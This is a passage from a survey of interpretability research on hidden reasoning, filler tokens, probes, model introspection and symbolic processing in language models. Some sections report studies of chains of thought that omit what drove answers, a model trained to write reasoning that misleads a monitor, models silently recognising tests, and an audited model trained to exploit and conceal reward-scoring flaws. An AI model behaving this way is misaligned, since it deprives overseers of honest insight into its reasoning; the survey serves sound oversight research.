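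These models probably had trouble recalling the second fact after the first had become available, which fits Biran and colleagues' suggestion that the second step starts too late. The number of steps doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. When Greenblatt put the facts into the prompt as tables and repeated the prompt, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly, and more than 75 percent of those with four steps. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that how a model learned the facts also matters. Models could not combine two invented facts that they had learned through fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one.

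Smaller models barely learn to answer questions that require an intermediate step. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on birth-year questions in a one-step version and a two-step version, which required identifying another person first. Every model got at least 99 percent of the one-step questions right. On the two-step questions, only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, reached about 50 percent, and most others stayed near chance. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the largest models' advantage.

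### Meaningless filler

Filler tokens are dots, counting sequences or other fixed text between the question and the answer. They give the model more positions to compute at, but because they are the same for every question, they can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. In theory, they should help with parallel work but not with longer sequences of steps.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found that filler could match written reasoning on certain tasks in small transformers trained to use it. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing. That has changed. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 newer models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The table shows six of them:

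| Model | Arithmetic, without / with filler (%) | Four-digit multiplication, without / with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 / 57.0 | 71.8 / 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 / 61.7 | 96.0 / 97.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 / 99.9 | 98.5 / 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 / 32.7 | 70.6 / 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 / 22.8 | 92.0 / 95.1 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 / 13.4 | 42.2 / 39.2 |

On Greenblatt's competition problems, counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45 to 51 percent, and repeating the problem five times worked equally well. Both gains are small compared with the gain from written reasoning, which raised accuracy to 91 percent. Astra gained more from filler: 500 numbers raised its accuracy by about 12 points, to nearly the level Opus 4.5 reached with written reasoning.

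In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied the filler positions in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Using the logit lens on DeepSeek V3, they found the first number at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

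They then tested whether the model used this content, using questions that require adding a given number to a fact. They copied the information available to later tokens at the filler positions from one run into a run on a question with a different fact. In the second run, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model wrote that answer 13 percent of the time. The filler positions therefore held information that affected the answer, though in most cases not enough to decide it.

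Filler computation also looked different from a written chain. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers as in an ordinary single pass, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The theory predicts this difference, although Brauer and colleagues present it as a visual comparison on one task.

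Some of the benefit of filler doesn't come from extra work on the question. In one test, Baherwani and colleagues found that filler improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication even when they blocked the filler positions from attending to the question. Using lists of animals or fruits as filler cut another Qwen model's accuracy from about 90 percent to almost zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format. Filler can also shift a model into a better or worse way of answering, so a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show hidden reasoning. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions, which the same effect may explain. Those gains were largest in small models, whereas Greenblatt found that weak models gained nothing.

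### Reading the outcome before the chain ends

If a probe can read the answer early in a chain of thought, the rest of the text may be unnecessary, or the probe may have read a guess that later steps would correct. The question may also have been easy enough to answer without a chain. Researchers can distinguish these cases by making the model answer at that point, and again with no chain at all. If the early answers are as accurate as those after the full chain, the model didn't need the remaining text to find them. If accuracy drops, the early reading was partly a guess. If the model does just as well with no chain, the questions were easy.

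Early stopping has worked on school mathematics. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) describes HALT-CoT, a method that ends the chain once the model's distribution over possible answers has narrowed enough. On GSM8K it used 15 to 30 percent fewer tokens and stayed within about 0.4 points of the full chain's accuracy, so the final part of those chains was mostly unneeded. On Greenblatt's competition problems, by contrast, writing added about 410 correct answers out of 907. In those cases, either the right answer wasn't readable before the chain began or the model couldn't use it.

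Most probe studies predict whether the final answer will be right, rather than what that answer will be. Zhang and others used such probes to check answers in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025). David trained linear probes on the model's states after only a few tokens of reasoning. For problems from the MATH benchmark, the average AUC after four tokens was 0.84, and the probe was right 76 percent of the time. David takes this as a sign that the model assesses its own chances of success early on.

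A simpler explanation is that the probe recognises hard problems. Half of David's problems were easy and half were hard, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1 percent of the easy ones and 32.1 percent of the hard ones. A rule that predicts success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one would be right 76.5 percent of the time, with an AUC of 0.77. The probe's AUC was 0.77 within the easy problems and 0.72 within the hard ones, so it detected more than this division. It could still have been detecting finer differences in difficulty, which a classifier might also find in the text of the problem.

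David also cut every reply off at 512 tokens, which left 566 of the 1,500 unfinished. For many problems, whether a reply counted as "eventually correct" may therefore have depended on whether it was short enough to finish. A probe could predict that from the problem without any information about whether the reasoning was sound.

The form of the reply can produce a similar signal. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) compared models' internal states just before right and wrong direct answers, then steered a few attention heads along the difference. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by an average of 16 points because the models began to write short derivations. Even without steering, right answers tended to open with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign. The difference between the states therefore reflected, at least partly, whether the model was about to write out steps.

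Probes can sometimes also read the final answer from internal states before it is written. According to Baherwani and colleagues, *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and others, 2026) found that they could do this long before a monitor could infer the answer from the text. Even when the text lags behind the computation in this way, the stopping test is still needed to show that the remaining steps did nothing, because a model can use them to check a provisional answer.

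Knowing that a chain of reasoning is likely to fail isn't enough to fix it. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, had models pause during a solution and ask a question about it. A probe could predict fairly well from the model's states before and after the question whether the solution would end up correct. When the predicted chance of success was low, a second copy of the model answered the question and the first rewrote the doubtful step. These rewrites broke correct solutions as often as they fixed wrong ones, much like the steering in Liu's medical experiments.

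### What correctness probes detect in failing chains

A wrong final answer leaves open whether the problem was too hard, the model was unlucky or one bad step ruined a good attempt. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, separated these cases in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They restarted each failed solution from many intermediate points, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. A solution counts as recoverable at a point if the success rate there, or at any later point, exceeds 10 percent. This gives three types of failure:

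- **Capability gap:** the solution is unrecoverable even from the bare problem.
- **Fatal step:** the solution is recoverable until a certain step and unrecoverable afterwards.
- **Near miss:** the solution stays recoverable to the end.

Capability gaps were the most common in both models. A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUC of 0.81. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. Most of what the probe detected was therefore also visible in the writing.

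In the larger model, the probe rated 81 percent of the solutions with a fatal step as more likely correct than not, but only 47 percent of the near misses. The rate for capability gaps was within two points of that for fatal steps. The probe was therefore wrong most often about the solutions least likely to recover. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that internal states reflect uncertainty more clearly than confident error. In a near miss, the model could still have reached either a right or a wrong answer, whereas after a fatal step it nearly always reaches a wrong one.

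However, the pattern depends partly on the probe. The first probe gave a randomly chosen solution with a fatal step a higher score than a randomly chosen near miss 76 percent of the time. A second probe, which used the same layers but was trained on the success rates of the restarts, did so 40 percent of the time. The probes also differed in design, so the change in training labels may not be the only reason for the gap. Either way, one probe's confidence is a poor guide to everything the states contain about a failure.

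Finding the fatal step was even harder. These steps tend to come late, so Subhnil and colleagues compared the probes with a rule that predicts a late step from the solution's length alone. No single probe beat the rule in either model. A probe trained specifically for this task did not beat it in any of ten runs on the smaller model, although an average of five such probes did in one of two settings. Part of the difficulty is that whether a step is fatal depends on whether the solution becomes recoverable again later, and a probe reads only the text so far.

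### Chains that omit what drove the answer

A written chain of reasoning can improve an answer and still leave out the reason for it. Researchers test this by planting something in the prompt that pushes the model towards one option and checking whether the chain mentions it. Brauer and colleagues summarise the main results. Turpin and colleagues (2023) put biased patterns into worked examples, and the models followed the patterns but gave plausible reasons that never mentioned them. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found similar after-the-fact justifications for comparison questions without any planted bias. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models hints about the answer. In many settings, the models mentioned a hint in fewer than 20 percent of the cases where they had relied on it, though the rate was much higher in some.

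These experiments are good evidence that chains can be incomplete. They are weaker evidence about whether models use the steps they do write, because a hint supplies the answer and the chain has nothing left to compute. When a problem is too hard for a single pass, at least some of the computation has to go through the text. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that it is difficult for models to hide their reasoning from a monitor in such cases. But the results for Astra suggest that the share of problems that require a chain is shrinking.

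In some tasks, the model clearly does use the text it writes to compute its answer. Brauer and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on artificial tasks and found that the intermediate results it wrote affected its answers. Mehrafarin and colleagues also found that patching internal states from a written chain of reasoning into a run where the model answers directly can change the answer, but often because the patch makes the model start reasoning in writing.

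Training can make a model's written reasoning contradict its answer. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for correct answers whose reasoning would mislead another model. It learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong one, but it still gave the early answer as its own. They also tried to train it to hide work on one question inside its reasoning about another, but this failed with every reward they used. In one version, the model wrote empty text instead of reasoning about the first question and got 96.5 percent of the second questions right. Deleting that text lowered accuracy to 94.4 percent, but replacing it with a single random token fully restored accuracy.

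## What models report about their own internal states

A written chain of reasoning can leave out what drove an answer, but researchers can also ask a model directly about its internal states. Because models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, they can write a convincing description even if it has nothing to do with their states. To check the description, researchers need to know what the states contain.

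### Adding a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by adding known concepts to the internal states of Anthropic's Claude models. The method, concept injection, combines steering with a question. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey recorded a model's state after the request "Tell me about {word}" and subtracted the average state for other words to get a vector for that word. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey added one word's vector at a single layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply.

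A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before naming the concept. Without the last condition, a model could infer from an out-of-place word in its own reply that something was steering it.

| Added to the states of Claude Opus 4.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 100 replies reported a thought |
| Concept vector, at the best layer and strength | about 20% successes |
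| The same, but the prompt invites the model to discuss any concept if it detects nothing | 18% successes |
| Random vector, four times as long | 9 of 100 replies reported a thought |

Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent, which is still far below 20 percent. The best layer for adding the vectors was about two thirds of the way through the model. At low injection strengths, the model usually answered that it detected nothing. At high strengths, it wrote about the concept instead of answering. When the concept was "dust", for example, it described a faint speck of dust. When Lindsey added vectors at later layers, the model sometimes denied detecting an injected thought, then wrote the word by accident, and only then reported the thought.

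In a successful trial, the model answers "yes" and then names the concept, and the naming is the less impressive part. A concept vector makes the concept's own word more probable, so once a reply has reached "the thought is about", steering alone can produce that word. The initial "yes" is harder to explain this way. The vectors produced no extra "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose usual answer was "no", which is evidence against a general tendency to agree.

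The results for random vectors suggest that the model can detect a disturbance without identifying it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites similar evidence that models notice an anomaly but often guess a common word such as "apple".

In another of Lindsey's tests, the experimenter forced the model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually called the word an accident. When the experimenter added the vector for "bread" to the model's states before the forced word, the model more often called the word intentional and made up a reason. Adding the vector after the forced word did not have this effect. The model's account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier states, as an accurate report would, but the experimenter could also produce a false report by changing those states.

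### Denials that depend on the prompt

A model's denial that a concept was injected is weak evidence that its internal states contain no sign of the injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which almost always denied the injection. The logit lens still showed a clear detection signal, which weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points.

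This looks like the badly placed cut-offs in yes-or-no tasks. Identification of the concept improved less. The information in the model's reports rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, while a perfect report would carry about 3.2 bits with nine possible concepts.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found further evidence for a cut-off. According to Singh and colleagues, a single learned vector improved detection reports in Gemma-3-27B by about 75 percent on new concepts and left most of the underlying computation unchanged. Macar and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges mostly through the training that turns a base model into an assistant. This fits Lindsey's results, in which no base model had more successes than false alarms.

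Models can also be trained directly to report their internal states. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that learned to report injected concepts, including some that were not used in training. As with other fine-tuning, however, the training may have created the ability.

A model may also be able to report only some parts of its state. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that a band of middle layers contains a distinct set of reportable representations. This might help explain why models did not report some of Lindsey's concepts at strengths that were enough for others.

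### Thinking of a word while writing something else

Lindsey also tested whether models can change their internal states on request. He asked a model to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". For comparison, he asked it to copy the sentence while *not* thinking about the word. He then measured how closely the model's internal states during copying aligned with the word's concept vector.

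Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, and most also represented it somewhat when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked nearly as well as an instruction, but mentioning it in a positive or negative phrase ("I often think about aquariums") had much less effect. In Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the last layer, so it hardly affected the copied text.

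A 2026 replication found the same difference in 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. Since even the smallest models show it, a simple mechanism seems more likely than models monitoring their own states. The instruction may just mark the word as relevant, so that attention carries it to later positions. The control was also limited, as two Qwen models deliberately answering questions wrongly could not lower a deception probe's score when told to suppress the signal.

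### Tampering with states or with the prompt

A model that reports an injected thought may only have detected that something is unusual. To test this, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi". A model that can identify the source of the disturbance should distinguish such a prompt from a vector added to its internal states.

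When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B roughly reproduced Lindsey's results. They also labelled some of the manipulated prompts as injected thoughts, which is understandable because neither answer was correct for those prompts. In a stricter test that added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injected thought", while Gemma mostly chose "nothing". Qwen2.5-72B hardly reported anything in either test.

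This is good evidence that a model can pass the original test without specifically recognising interference with its states. It is less decisive about Claude, which Singh and colleagues could not test because outsiders have no access to its states. The choice of layer may also matter. Their best setting for Llama added the vector at layer 2 of 80, where a state still largely reflects the word at that position, so the change may have been close to a change in the text. They also searched later layers, and kept the settings at which the models were most often right.

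Singh and colleagues also examined tests in which a model predicts labels computed from its own states. Ji-An and colleagues projected the model's states for each sentence onto a direction and split the results into two groups. They then put labelled sentences in the prompt and asked the model to label new ones. But a linear classifier given only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did about as well as the model.

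In a related test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, Llama 3 70B had to predict a label for how strongly its internal states favoured a remembered fact over a contradictory one in the prompt. It was right 46 percent of the time. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 percent of the time, and always choosing the most common label would have been right 42 percent of the time. The model's score is therefore not evidence that it used its internal states to make the predictions.

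As a further control, Singh and colleagues trained the probe that defines the labels on randomly shuffled data, so the labels no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. This shows that its earlier success depended on meaning. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks access to its states, because an arbitrary direction among thousands may be hard to learn from a few hundred examples even with that access. Training a classifier on the states with the same examples would show how hard the direction is to learn.

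Singh and colleagues say that a test of introspection should use labels that depend on the model's internal states and cannot be inferred from the input. But the input and the fixed weights together determine those states, so a reader who knew the weights and had unlimited computing power could work out the labels. The requirement therefore makes sense only for a reader with limited computing power, as is also true of usable information.

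They also argue that passing such a test wouldn't be enough. A model that labels the sentiment of a review reads its own states, but nobody calls that introspection. Introspection in their strong sense requires a second computation that monitors the first, and only evidence about the mechanism can establish that. Lindsey, who commented on their paper, also co-wrote the study by Macar and colleagues, which traced the detection of injected concepts in Gemma to a distributed circuit. Singh and colleagues call that work an important first step, but think the circuit could still be a general anomaly detector.

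### What a request calls for

A less demanding test is whether a model can put into words something that a probe reads from its states. *Structured but Silent* did this with three yes-or-no properties of a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and whether it changes anything, for example by making a booking. The probes read the state at the end of the prompt. In a separate run, the same model saw the definitions and four labelled examples and classified the request in writing. The table gives the share of 920 requests for which all three labels were right:

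| Model | Probe (%) | Best text-only classifier (%) | Model's written labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 86.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8 | 86.0 | 69.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 54.4 |

The text-only classifier uses only counts of words and short strings of characters, yet it beats every model's written labels by at least 16 points. For Llama, it beats them by 18 points, compared with 26 for the probe. The probe and the text-only classifier each learned from 1,600 labelled requests, whereas four examples can't illustrate all eight combinations of labels. Most of the gap between the probe and the written labels may therefore come from training on the labelling scheme rather than from information that the model can't express.

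The probes' remaining advantage of 7 to 9 points is better evidence that the answer is easier to read from the internal states. The paper does not test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool, and its authors accept that other prompts or further training might close the gap.

### A second model as translator

Researchers can give a language model's internal states to a second model, usually a copy of the first, and have the second model describe them instead of asking the first. In Patchscopes, the experimenter copies a state into a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and lets the second model continue the text. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the second model to answer questions about states.

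Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether written descriptions of a model's internal states depend on those states. On a common benchmark of simple facts, such as a country's currency, LIT answered 64 percent of questions correctly with Llama 3.1 8B, and Patchscopes answered 38 percent. The same model also answered 64 percent correctly when given only the original text, without the internal states.

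They then fine-tuned the model under study on biographies of invented people, which the describing model had never seen. In one version, each person's details fitted their name. In another, the researchers shuffled the details, and in a third both names and details were fantasy. The table shows how often each method gave the right country:

| Biographies | Text only (%) | Patchscopes (%) | LIT (%) |
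|---|---|---|---|
| Details fit the name | 36 | 17 | 72 |
| Shuffled details | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Fantasy names and details | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIT's 72 percent came mostly from what a name suggests about a person's origin. For the model trained on shuffled details, the descriptions matched the original details better than the shuffled ones it had learned. Li and colleagues also reversed the fantasy test, so that the describing model had learned about the people and the model under study had not. LIT still answered 12 to 45 percent of questions correctly, depending on the attribute, although the states could not have contained the answers. Guessing explains part of this, since each attribute had at most ten values.

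The failures on fantasy people are less conclusive. When Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on similar states, it got only 18 to 38 percent right, so the details may not have been easy to read from such states. A model can store where someone comes from without retrieving it every time it processes their name.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that translating a model's internal states into text can give a monitor more information than the conversation does only if the states hold something that the input lacks, such as a secret the model learned in fine-tuning. It reports that Karvonen and colleagues recovered such secrets with "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about another model's states.

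### Descriptions that must rebuild the state

The most developed of these methods doesn't need questions with known answers for its main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of the model under study. The first receives a state h in place of a word's vector and writes a description z. The second reads only z and tries to reconstruct h. Training reduces the squared distance between the state and its reconstruction:

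loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text to keep the descriptions readable. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the first copy for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions. The finished systems accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variance of the states in three Claude models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this score compares vectors, so it does not measure how much of a description is true.

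Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran several other checks. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction only slightly, which makes a private code between the two copies unlikely. On tasks where the researchers knew what the states should contain, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only a little (from 83 to 86 percent on one classification task). The descriptions also contained many false details. For example, a description of a text on Korean history might name a source that the text never mentions. The rate of such errors did not fall with training. Broad themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at several tokens.

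Editing a description of a model's internal state tests whether its content affects the model's output. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, reconstructed activations from both versions and steered the model along the difference. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In a second test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme test because the edit didn't contain the words the model went on to write.

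In another case, training data provided an independent check on the descriptions. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. The researchers then found faulty training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies had not.

The researchers also used the method to look for signs that a model recognised a test without saying so in writing. For 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions mentioned being tested in more than 5 percent of transcripts. In seven of those evaluations, no written reply mentioned it. The rate generally fell when the researchers made prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from recognising a test. They treat the rate as a relative measure, not as the model's estimate of the chance that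 it is being tested.

The hardest test was an audit of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its replies, and to conceal this. Auditing agents with access to the descriptions could find the cause without seeing the training data. But the describing model was a copy of the audited model and had learned about these flaws from the same documents, so it could have supplied the cause from its own weights, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. However, descriptions of a later layer, also written by a copy of the audited model, often mentioned particular habits the audited model had learned to exploit but did not mention the scoring system, which is evidence that the copy's own knowledge does not fully explain the audit's success.

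## Symbolic or distributed: what kind of processing the evidence shows

Researchers may know that a model's states contain an answer and that the model uses it, but not how the model computed it. A model that correctly calls 91 divisible by 7 could have applied a rule that works for any number, or combined many partial associations that happen to favour YES. Long before language models existed, cognitive scientists argued about which of these a neural network can do, and papers on language models still use their terms.

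### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are the wrong kind of theory of the mind. Connectionists modelled thinking with networks of simple units that pass activity along weighted connections. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the classical view that thinking operates on symbols made of parts, as sentences are made of words. Both sides agreed that the mind represents the world but disagreed about whether its representations have this structure.

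The main argument starts from the fact that anyone who knows English and understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A tourist with a phrase book could know one and not the other, because a tourist memorises each phrase separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this feature of fluent speakers systematicity, and say that thought has it too. They explain it by saying that the two thoughts consist of the same parts, so anyone who can form one can form the other.

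A network with one unit for each whole thought would have to acquire the two thoughts separately. Splitting thoughts into features doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a network with separate units for "John as lover" and "John as loved" could have either one without the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can be built to run a symbolic system, as a computer's circuits do. But in their view, the symbols then explain the thinking, and the network only describes the hardware. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for connectionists. If networks can't explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing symbols, they are no alternative to the classical theory.

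Fodor and Pylyshyn say it makes little difference whether one unit or a pattern over many units represents an item, so finding a distributed code in a language model is not evidence against symbolic processing. They also say that a classical machine needs no explicit rules, since its program can be wired in, as long as the structures it operates on are explicit. Failing to find a written-out rule in a network's weights is therefore not evidence against symbolic processing either.

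Another of their arguments applies poorly to transformers. A Turing machine can be given more tape without changing its program, whereas adding memory units to a 1980s network changed its connections and therefore its computation. A transformer uses the same weights at every token position, so a longer text gives it more states to work with without changing the network, at least up to its maximum input length.

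### Binding with tensor products

At about the same time, Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, showed how a network could represent structure without giving each part its own units. A structure is treated as a set of roles with fillers. In "John loves the girl", John fills the role of lover and the girl fills the role of loved. Suppose the vectors are

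John = (1, 2), the girl = (3, 1)

lover = (1, 1), loved = (1, −1)

Adding the two fillers gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom, so simple addition loses the roles. Smolensky's method multiplies every number of the filler by every number of its role, which gives a grid called a tensor product. It then adds the grids:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| John × lover, top row | 1 | 1 |
| John × lover, bottom row | 2 | 2 |
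| The girl × loved, top row | 3 | −3 |
| The girl × loved, bottom row | 1 | −1 |
| **Sum, top row** | **4** | **−2** |
| **Sum, bottom row** | **3** | **1** |

The network keeps only the four numbers of the sum. To find out who the lover is, it multiplies each row by the lover vector, adds up the products and divides by 2, the squared length of that vector:

((4 × 1 − 2 × 1) / 2, (3 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 2) = (1, 2) = John

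In the same way, the loved vector gives (3, 1), which is the vector for the girl. For "the girl loves John", the grid has (4, 2) as its top row and (3, −1) as its bottom row, and the same steps give the girl as the lover and John as the loved.

Every number in the grid depends on both people, so the code is fully distributed. The network can still recover each filler exactly because the two role vectors are at right angles. Roles that are independent but not at right angles also work, with a different vector for reading them out. With two numbers per role, only two roles can be independent. A third role, such as (1, 0), is half the sum of the other two, so reading it would return a mixture of John and the girl. Smolensky points out that such a memory becomes gradually less reliable as it fills up, instead of working perfectly until it runs out of space.

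Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a written sentence contains the word "John", whereas no part of the grid is John. On their view, a part that isn't there can't cause anything, so it can't explain systematicity. This conclusion seems premature, because researchers can test whether later layers of a network respond to the recovered filler. A better objection is that the method permits systematicity without guaranteeing it, since a network could still learn one vector for John as lover and an unrelated one for John as loved. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes that it had generally been unclear whether such models met the challenge.

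### Variables, conventions and a very large lookup table

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that a mind needs variables, and operations that apply to whatever a variable contains. The simplest such operation is copying. If a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, the last digit is 0 in every example, so the network never learns to output a 1 there and copies 1111 as 1110. A person who understands the task can copy any number. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could learn patterns such as ABA ("ga ti ga") and recognise them in syllables they had not heard before.

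Researchers in a different tradition study how a system uses symbols instead of how it computes. In *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021) start from the idea that a symbol has meaning only because its users agree on it, as they agree that a flag stands for a country. They reserve the term "symbolic behaviour" for behaviour that shows a grasp of such conventions. A fluent user can accept a new convention, invent one, fit it in with others, change it when it stops being useful, and explain the reasons for it. A system can have each of these abilities to a greater or lesser degree.

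By this standard, Santoro and colleagues found the language models of 2021 good at accepting conventions, since the models could use an invented verb correctly after reading its definition. The models had some success at naming what unrelated concepts have in common, but did not change a word's meaning to propose a better one. The assessment is too old to be strong evidence about current models. The more lasting claim is that symbol use is not the same as any particular computation or type of representation.

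The philosopher Ned Block published the standard objection to behavioural criteria of this kind in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass any test of that length just by looking up the next line. Systems that behave the same way can therefore process information very differently. No such machine could ever be built, as Santoro and colleagues could reply, but smaller amounts of memorisation can still make a model look more general than it is.

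### ABA and ABB in a language model

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for variables inside language models using nearly the same task the infants were given. A prompt contains two complete examples of a pattern and the start of a third, such as "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and "ks ixe". The pattern here is ABA, so the next token should be "ks"; if the examples followed ABB, it should be "ixe". The tokens were random, and Llama-3.1 70B answered correctly 95 percent of the time.

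Block's lookup table can't explain this. Each prompt uses six different tokens, so even with only 10,000 tokens to choose from there are about 10²⁴ prompts for each rule, and the model has 70 billion weights. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head solve the task in sequence:

| Kind of head | Layers | Where it looks | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | early | from the third item of an example to the earlier item it repeats | the variable, A or B |
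| Symbolic induction | middle | from the end of the prompt to the third item of each example | the variable that should come next |
| Retrieval | late | from the end of the prompt to the item with that variable in the unfinished example | the token itself |

They count this as symbol processing because the code for a variable should be the same whichever token fills it, and the variable should work as a pointer to content that the model stores elsewhere.

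To separate variables from tokens, they patched states between carefully matched prompts:

| Run | Examples | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Source for variables | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| Source for tokens | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

In the source prompt used to test for variables, each example ends in the same token as in the target prompt, but that token repeats the second item instead of the first. The answer to both prompts is "ks", so copying the state should change nothing if it contains only a token. If the state contains the variable, the model should apply ABB to "ks ixe" and write "ixe", which isn't the answer to either prompt. This makes the test much more convincing than most patching experiments, because carrying over the source's answer can't produce that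 result.

In the source prompt for the token patch, the rule stays the same and the answer changes, so the patch should have an effect only where the states contain the token itself. Yang and colleagues scored both patches by how far they shifted the logit of "ixe" relative to that of "ks". The variable patch had an effect in early layers at the third item of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. The token patch had an effect in later layers at the end of the prompt. This order matches what would be expected from the three kinds of head.

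The scores measure how far the margin shifted, not how often the answer changed. Single abstraction heads shifted it by at most about half a logit, so the work must be spread over many heads. To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers removed them one by one, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero for all three kinds. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of the model's heads to get the same result. This is a weak control because some of the lowest scores were negative, meaning that those heads lowered the margin of the expected answer. Removing random heads is a fairer control, and it also did far less damage. The ablations don't show whether the heads are specific to abstract rules, since removing them might damage many other abilities.

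The heads' outputs were only partly abstract. The table gives the correlation between the similarities among outputs and the pattern expected if the outputs encoded only variables or only tokens:

| Kind of head | Match with variables | Match with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
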